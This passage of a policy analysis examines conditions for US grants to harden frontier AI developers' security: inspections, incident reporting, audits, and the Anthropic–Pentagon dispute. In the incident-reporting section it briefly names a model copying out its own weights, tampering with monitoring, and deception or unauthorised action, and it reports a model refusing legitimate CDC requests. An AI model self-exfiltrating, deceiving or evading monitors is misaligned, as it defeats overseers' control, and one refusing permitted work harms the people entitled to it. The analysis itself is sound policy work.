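Much of the debate in Washington concerns access to models. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November bill that would require developers to give the NSA access before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

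These reviews test models for dangerous capabilities. They may not reveal whether an employee can carry a model's weights out on a hard drive, so the other kinds of access are more useful for a security hardening grant.

Under RAND's mandatory model, inspectors would visit sites and interview security staff, developers and executives. They would also watch how the company trains models and responds to incidents, and compare what they saw with its written security plan. The Banks–Gillibrand bill focuses on records, specifically the company's policies on vetting staff, stopping insider threats, controlling access and protecting its supply chain, and information on who can access the model weights.

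The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, so a developer that sells in Europe has to be ready to give that access with or without a funding condition. California's law relies on published documents and reports, with no routine inspections, so requiring developers to give US officials access to their offices and staff would be a substantial new burden.

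Developers' main objection is likely to be that their secrets will leak. Officials could accidentally reveal a training method to a competitor, or move to a rival company and remember what they saw. Spies also target government computers. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of having its weights stolen. If it gives the government a copy with the same independent risk, the chance that at least one copy is stolen rises to about 4 percent, so a condition meant to reduce the risk of theft would almost double it.

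A funder can check compliance without ever taking the model's weights. Its testers can query the model on the developer's servers, and its inspectors can read network diagrams on site, which also keeps the diagrams out of files that the public can request. Intel's original CHIPS agreement is a precedent, since it let the company withhold its manufacturing recipes from auditors. An AI developer could similarly withhold its training methods while showing who has permission to copy the finished model.

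The developer shouldn't choose everything the inspector sees, or it could keep some sites closed, as Stealth Communications did with the FCC. An AI grant could list the kinds of rooms and records that officials may inspect and let officials choose among them at short notice.

### Incident reporting

An incident-reporting condition has to define what counts as an incident. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), an earlier bill by Gillibrand, has a detailed definition. It includes:

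- theft of weights or unauthorised access to them, including a model's own attempts to copy its weights out;
- attempts by foreign adversaries to get sensitive information, for example through compromised staff;
- attacks on suppliers that could affect the model;
- tampering with training data, safety filters or monitoring systems;
- the discovery of a serious weakness or a hidden way into the system;
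- worrying behaviour that the company hasn't previously disclosed, such as deception or unauthorised action by the model.

This list would cover many important incidents, but parts of it are very broad. The theft category includes "credible evidence" of an attempt. A large developer may receive phishing emails every day, and if each one requires an urgent report, officials may overlook a successful attack. The Secretary of Defense could also add any incident that needs timely notice for national security. Companies can't prepare for categories that haven't been added yet, so a new category should apply to a company only after the Pentagon has told the company about it.

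To manage the volume of reports, RAND's mandatory model would have developers report significant breaches within 72 hours and summarise failed intrusions and other minor events once a quarter. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would give companies 72 hours to report acute national-security risks, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report serious weaknesses or worrying model behaviour. It would also require them to recertify their security information at least every 90 days.

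| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | 72 hours or seven days | The Defense Department |
| RAND's mandatory model | 72 hours, or quarterly for minor events | An expanded version of CAISI |
| California law | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York law, from 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
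| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |

A reporting deadline also depends on which event it is counted from. Suppose a security team sees a large transfer from a server at 9 a.m. on Monday and confirms at 3 p.m. on Wednesday that it contained weights. If a 72-hour deadline runs from when the team notices the transfer, the report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it runs from confirmation, the report is due at 3 p.m. on Saturday, and the company has a reason to investigate slowly. The seven-day deadline in the Banks–Gillibrand bill creates this incentive, because it runs from when the company discovers that a problem is material. A funder could instead ask for a short first report once the company reasonably suspects theft, and let the company correct the details later without penalty.

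California's law counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A spy who quietly copied a model might cause no visible harm for years, so the developer might never have to report the theft under that provision. A funding condition could fill this gap by requiring developers to report all weight theft. Making them report fatal accidents again, which the law already requires, would mostly add paperwork.

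One theft could still require reports to several governments. Mitch and colleagues found that companies were already confused by the number of federal agencies they had to deal with, and recommended a single federal contact for AI developers. A funder could reduce this work by accepting a copy of any report that contains the same facts. Similarly, California's emergency office can already recognise equivalent federal reporting rules.

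Companies may also fear that an honest report will help someone sue them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they voluntarily share signs of cyberattacks, but it was due to expire on 11 December 2026. The House version of the defence bill would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations asked Congress in November to keep that provision.

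Extending the Act might not be enough for AI developers. Mitch and colleagues want Congress to make clear that the Act covers them and weaknesses specific to AI. A report required as a condition of a grant may also not count as voluntary sharing. Congress could bar the use of the report as evidence in private lawsuits, while still letting people sue over the breach and prove it in other ways. The protection shouldn't cover a company that lies or hides a theft. Such a company could also be liable under the False Claims Act if it has certified that its reports are complete.

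Confidentiality also depends on who sees the report after the agency does. Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, the Defense Secretary would have to tell two congressional committees about an urgent notice within seven days. This would let Congress check whether the Pentagon acts on the reports, but a developer would reasonably worry about a leak before it had fixed the weakness. The first notice to Congress could leave out technical details that would help an attacker. RAND's mandatory model also includes a yearly public summary of common failures, without company names, so other developers could learn from those failures.

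### Security audits

In a security audit, someone outside the security team checks whether stated protections exist and work. The auditor needs a standard to check against, and no existing one fully covers frontier AI. IFP proposes adapting several US government standards, including the highest level of the Pentagon's certification scheme, but acknowledges that they don't cover everything needed to stop the most sophisticated attackers.

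Mitch and colleagues compared five existing sets of security guidance with 126 measures that RAND had recommended for protecting model weights. They found no detailed standard for several of the most important measures, such as monitoring every interaction with the weights. An October 2026 bill would have NIST and industry develop voluntary standards against distillation, in which an outsider uses a model's answers to copy its abilities. But the bill sets no deadline for the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. A funder starting now would have to write its own list of controls into the grant and update it as standards appear.

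RAND's mandatory model combines fixed controls with goals. A fixed control, such as a second login step for everyone who can reach the weights, is easy to check but may become outdated. A goal might be to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights, which leaves the developer free to choose the best method. But an auditor can't prove that no state could ever succeed, so a developer wouldn't know when it had met the goal. A developer that could lose its whole grant for missing the goal would have good reason to refuse the money.

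A funder can turn the goal into a condition that an auditor can test. One measure that Mitch and colleagues discuss is limiting how much data can leave a system, so that a thief can't quickly remove a whole model. Suppose the model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the server can send out only 10 gigabytes a day. A thief using that route would need 100 days, which gives the security team time to notice. An auditor can test the limit by putting a dummy file of the same size on the server and trying to remove it faster. Like checking whether a Huawei radio is gone, this requires less judgment than deciding whether security is "reasonable", but the developer could raise the limit after the auditor leaves.

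Mitch and colleagues warn that a government scheme could produce a "checklist mentality", in which companies do the minimum and stop trying to improve. To prevent this, their mandatory model includes penetration tests by government specialists, who already offer free tests to defence contractors. Document review is still useful, for example to check whether a departing employee's access ended on time, because a short penetration test might miss the old account. Protecting whistleblowers can also help, since staff see what happens between audits.

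The auditor also needs to be independent. Under RAND's federal-use model, the developer would choose an outside auditor from an accredited list. If the developer also paid the auditor, it could avoid auditors known for tough tests, and auditors would know that failing a client might lose them future work. The funder could choose the auditor from the same list and pay the fee out of the grant. The developer should still be able to reject an auditor that also works for a competitor.

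If a developer fails an audit, Mitch and colleagues would give it time to fix the problem, perhaps 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. Under their mandatory model, a developer that still didn't comply could face fines, public exposure or a temporary halt to training. They suggest that fines for the worst violations could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue.

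For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the limit would be $400 million, which its fines would reach after 78 days. For one with revenue of $200 million, the limit would be $4 million, less than the assumed starting fine. A small developer with a very capable model might therefore find it cheaper to pay the fine than to make an expensive security fix. A funder could put more pressure on the developer by halting its training, but would need a law or a clear contract term to do so.

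The simplest penalty under a grant is to withhold the next payment until the developer passes a second test. Demanding all the money back after one failed test would encourage developers to ask for easy tests and hide weaknesses from the auditor. Full repayment makes more sense for a developer that lies, blocks the audit or refuses to make repairs. The funder also has to be willing to use these penalties. The Federation of American Scientists says that agencies recover money over procedural faults but "almost never" withhold it when grantees break the substantive requirements of their grants.

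Of the three conditions, an outside security audit probably goes furthest beyond existing law. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but doesn't make them hire an outside security auditor. The EU requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the physical infrastructure they run on, but leaves more room for argument about whether a developer's defences are adequate. A funder that wants the most added security from each new requirement should therefore ask for a demanding test of the defences before asking for another published policy.

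## Which government terms AI developers have accepted and refused

Frontier AI developers' other dealings with the US government offer the best clues to how they would respond to a security grant. Several developers have let officials test unreleased models, and six technology companies have promised to use outside auditors. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon excluded the company from military contracts.

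### Testing agreements with CAISI

Five developers have testing agreements with CAISI. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

The agreements let officials evaluate a model before and after its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. If a public model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen on classified systems. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations,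 including some of unreleased models.

In return, developers get the findings, including advice from national-security specialists they could not easily hire. NIST calls the resulting product improvements voluntary, so CAISI apparently can't order a developer to fix a problem. The announcement mentions no payments or penalties, which suggests that R, the expected repayment or penalty in the participation inequality, is close to zero.

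The agreements are good evidence that large developers will let the government see models they otherwise guard closely, but much weaker evidence of whether those developers would let inspectors check their security.

### The June order and the September accord

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to only some models. Agencies must build a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and a model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order asks participating developers to share these models with the government before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

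The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The paper argues that this leaves no outsider to catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluation standards and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on developers for money, though adding another assessor would take time.

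The administration then drew up a framework under the order but had not published it as of mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The order asks for access only from developers that choose to take part, so it stops short of a licence, which a company normally needs before it can sell something. But a developer that sells to federal agencies may worry that declining would lose it business. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. The clearest sign that the scheme is voluntary would be a developer that released a covered model without taking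 part and kept its contracts.

The cost of taking part depends heavily on when the government's 30 days of access begin. If a new model would earn its developer $20 million a day, starting the access after the developer's own final tests would postpone $600 million of revenue, while overlapping it with those tests would cost almost nothing.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

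The accord shows that six large companies will publicly accept the idea of an external audit, which looks relevant to security grants. But the promise is unenforceable, and a company can later choose a lenient auditor or a narrow audit, so the accord leaves open how the six would react to a strict one.

### What Anthropic accepted before it refused

Anthropic had agreed to a good deal of government scrutiny before its dispute with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude also passed the security reviews for handling the government's most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon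 agreement worth up to $200 million.

This vetting is the part of the dispute most relevant to security funding. It suggests that a frontier developer will accept a long and intrusive check of its own security if the reward is large enough. The reward here was access to a whole market, which is worth far more than one grant.

Anthropic also gave up technical control of its models once it had delivered them to the Pentagon or a contractor. It could not see how officials used them, change them or shut them down, so its only limits on military use were promises in a contract.

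### The terms the Pentagon demanded

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon or its partners. He also said he might instead declare the company essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

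Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The department's chief information officer then gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

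OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. The Pentagon could therefore do without one developer, whereas a grant programme to protect a particular company's weights depends on that company taking part.

### The reasons on each side

Amodei defended Anthropic's limits by telling the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough to limit surveillance, because AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic said that dropping these limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon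 switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use a weapon within the law, and that a supplier should not be able to overrule them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer under attack may not have time for that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

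In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank whose views are close to the administration's. He argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a military relying on a supplier faces real uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This is a sound reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for tasks such as writing its payroll software.

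The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. The restrictions in the court record are narrower. Whether they amount to the same thing depends on what counts as lethal autonomous warfare, a term that may or may not cover software that recommends targets.

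### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two separate laws to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged them in different courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national-security system. She found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had punished it for criticising the administration. She noted that Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here". Agencies were also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its cybersecurity model, while the government was calling the company a security risk.

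On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from its supply chain. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". The majority decided that the Pentagon didn't need to show bad intent, only that Anthropic's training of the model could limit military operations. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

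One of the majority's examples was Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin's account makes this less worrying, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the example shows that a model can refuse a legitimate government request without anyone intending it, and a refusal during combat could lead to deaths.

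The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was retaliating against Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The second explanation may alarm other developers more. A company can avoid retaliation for public statements by negotiating quietly, but it could still be excluded for refusing a term.

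| Measure | What it did | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Blocked by the California court |
| Hegseth's announcement | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Blocked by the California court |
| Designation under the "adversary" law | Excluded Anthropic from national-security systems | Blocked by the California court |
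| Designation under the 2018 supply-chain law | Excludes Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts | In force |

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court appeared not to have decided by the start of December.

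### A grant for a large developer and a small one

A typical grant would mean little to a large developer like Anthropic, which took in an unaudited $16.96 billion from July to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. At that rate, about $184 million a day, Anthropic's whole $200 million Pentagon agreement was worth roughly 26 hours of revenue.

Even a rich company should take a $20 million grant if the conditions cost it less than that. But the cost of the conditions tends to grow with the company, while the grant stays the same. A large developer has more offices and servers for an auditor to inspect, and a leak of its training methods would do more damage because its business is worth more. Conditions that cost Anthropic just 0.1 percent of one quarter's revenue would use up $17 million of the grant.

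Suppose the government offers $20 million towards a $25 million project to isolate the computers that hold a developer's model weights. In return, the developer must accept outside security audits, report incidents and admit inspectors. A small developer with $40 million in annual revenue values the better protection at $15 million, so it would not build the system without help. A large developer would build it anyway, so the grant saves it the full $20 million.

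| Invented figures, $ million | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gain from the grant | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Non-cash benefit (B) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compliance cost (K) | −2.0 | −6.0 |
| Expected repayment (R) | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Lost control or confidentiality (L) | −4.0 | −40.0 |
| **Surplus** | **4.0** | **−25.4** |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse |

The small developer's gain is the $15 million of protection minus its $5 million share of the cost. Its expected repayment is higher because it has fewer staff to keep track of the rules. In the table, its chance of having to repay the grant is 5 percent, compared with 2 percent for the large developer.

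Even a $25 million grant covering the whole project would leave the large developer $20.5 million worse off. The company would need a grant of about $46 million to accept, which is far more than the project costs. A security programme that reimburses invoices could not pay that much.

The result depends mostly on L. The invented value of $40 million isn't extravagant, since it equals only about five hours of Anthropic's revenue. But a large developer that put L below $14.6 million would take the grant, so limiting what inspectors can copy or see might be cheaper than raising the grant.

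Small developers also have fewer ways to raise money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. But large developers don't necessarily have money to spare. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed about $895 billion to future spending, nearly all of it on computing. A $20 million grant would make no visible difference to either figure.

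### What might persuade a large developer

In the example, the large developer would accept if the non-cash benefit rose from $1 million to more than $26.4 million. Some government services could plausibly be worth that much.

Threat intelligence is one inducement a government can offer developers to accept its terms. Suppose a theft of its weights would cost a developer $5 billion, and the chance of one is 2 percent each year. If classified warnings about particular hackers cut that chance to 1.4 percent, they would be worth $30 million a year. The warnings would have to be specific enough to act on, and the developer would need cleared staff to receive them. Since the government can also share warnings without a grant, they are an inducement only if refusing the terms means losing them.

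The government can also vet staff against intelligence and police records that companies don't hold. This would help most with jobs such as managing the servers that store the weights, where one disloyal employee could do enormous damage. But if each check took as long as Anthropic's 18-month facility vetting, a developer would lose many of the people it wanted to hire. Some researchers might also leave rather than give officials their personal history.

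Legal protection could make it less risky for a developer to report a break-in honestly. After the Pentagon dispute, a developer might also want a promise that the government won't punish it for refusing new terms later. A grant agreement could make that promise for the grant itself. It probably couldn't stop a future Secretary from using the 2018 supply-chain law against the developer, so a broader promise would need an act of Congress.

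A developer might accept conditions in the hope of avoiding a stricter law. Suppose a security mandate would cost it $150 million, and a successful voluntary programme would make the mandate 20 percentage points less likely. The programme would be worth $30 million to the developer, but its rivals would also benefit, whether or not they joined. If the developer's own participation lowered the chance of a mandate by only 4 points, joining would gain it $6 million, too little to change its decision. This incentive works better if the government makes the offer to all the large developers together and proceeds only if most accept.

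A developer that thinks the same duties are coming anyway might as well take the $20 million.

### Whether developers were free to refuse

Developers may have accepted government testing because they feared what would happen if they refused. A company that turns down an ordinary grant is no worse off than before, whereas Anthropic lost its Pentagon business. Write P for the penalty a firm expects for refusing. It now accepts if:

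V − C + B + P > K + R + L

The large developer in the example was $25.4 million short. It would still sign if it thought refusing the grant would endanger a federal contract that earned it $26 million in profit. Observers could not tell from its signature that it would have refused the grant if it had felt free to. Similarly, the largest banks' acceptance of rescue money in 2008 is weak evidence that they liked the terms.

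The timing of the CAISI agreements helps somewhat to separate the two explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, long before the Pentagon threatened anyone, so fear of the same treatment can't explain their decision. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed two months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic, and may have wanted the test results or wanted to look cooperative. Similarly, Anthropic signed the White House accord four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, when it had a strong reason to improve relations with the administration.

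Acceptance still puts an upper limit on how much the developers dislike testing, because they would have refused if its drawbacks had outweighed the benefits and the penalty combined. That limit is informative when the penalty is small, but a penalty of several billion dollars sets it so high that it rules out very little.

A refusal under threat is stronger evidence of what a developer values. Anthropic refused even though Hegseth had told it three days before the deadline what he would do if it did. The company later told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had a reason to give the court a high figure, and it may have expected judges to block the worst of the measures, as they did in March. Even so, it evidently cared far more about the two restrictions than about a $200 million agreement. A larger payment would probably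 not have changed its answer, just as a larger security grant would not have satisfied the rabbi who believed the terms broke a commandment.

Anthropic's revenue has since grown quickly, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to almost $17 billion in the third. But the California court had suspended the broadest measures from 26 March, so this growth doesn't show that refusing cost the company little. Before the suspension, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about the ban, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

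Refusing would be much harder for a small developer. If $30 million of its $40 million revenue came from military contractors, the same designation could put it out of business before a court ruled. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Small companies may therefore accept terms both because they need the money and because they couldn't survive the penalty, which makes their acceptance especially hard to interpret.

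The refusal also concerned how the Pentagon would use Claude, not how Anthropic protects its weights. A developer could object strongly to autonomous weapons and still welcome a security audit, or the reverse.

A security programme could better learn whether developers find its terms acceptable if they could refuse without risking their federal business. The agency running it could withhold the names of developers that decline from the officials who award contracts, and state in the offer that declining will not count against them. Developers might not believe this at first. But if a few refused and kept their federal business, acceptance by others would be some evidence that they found the terms reasonable.
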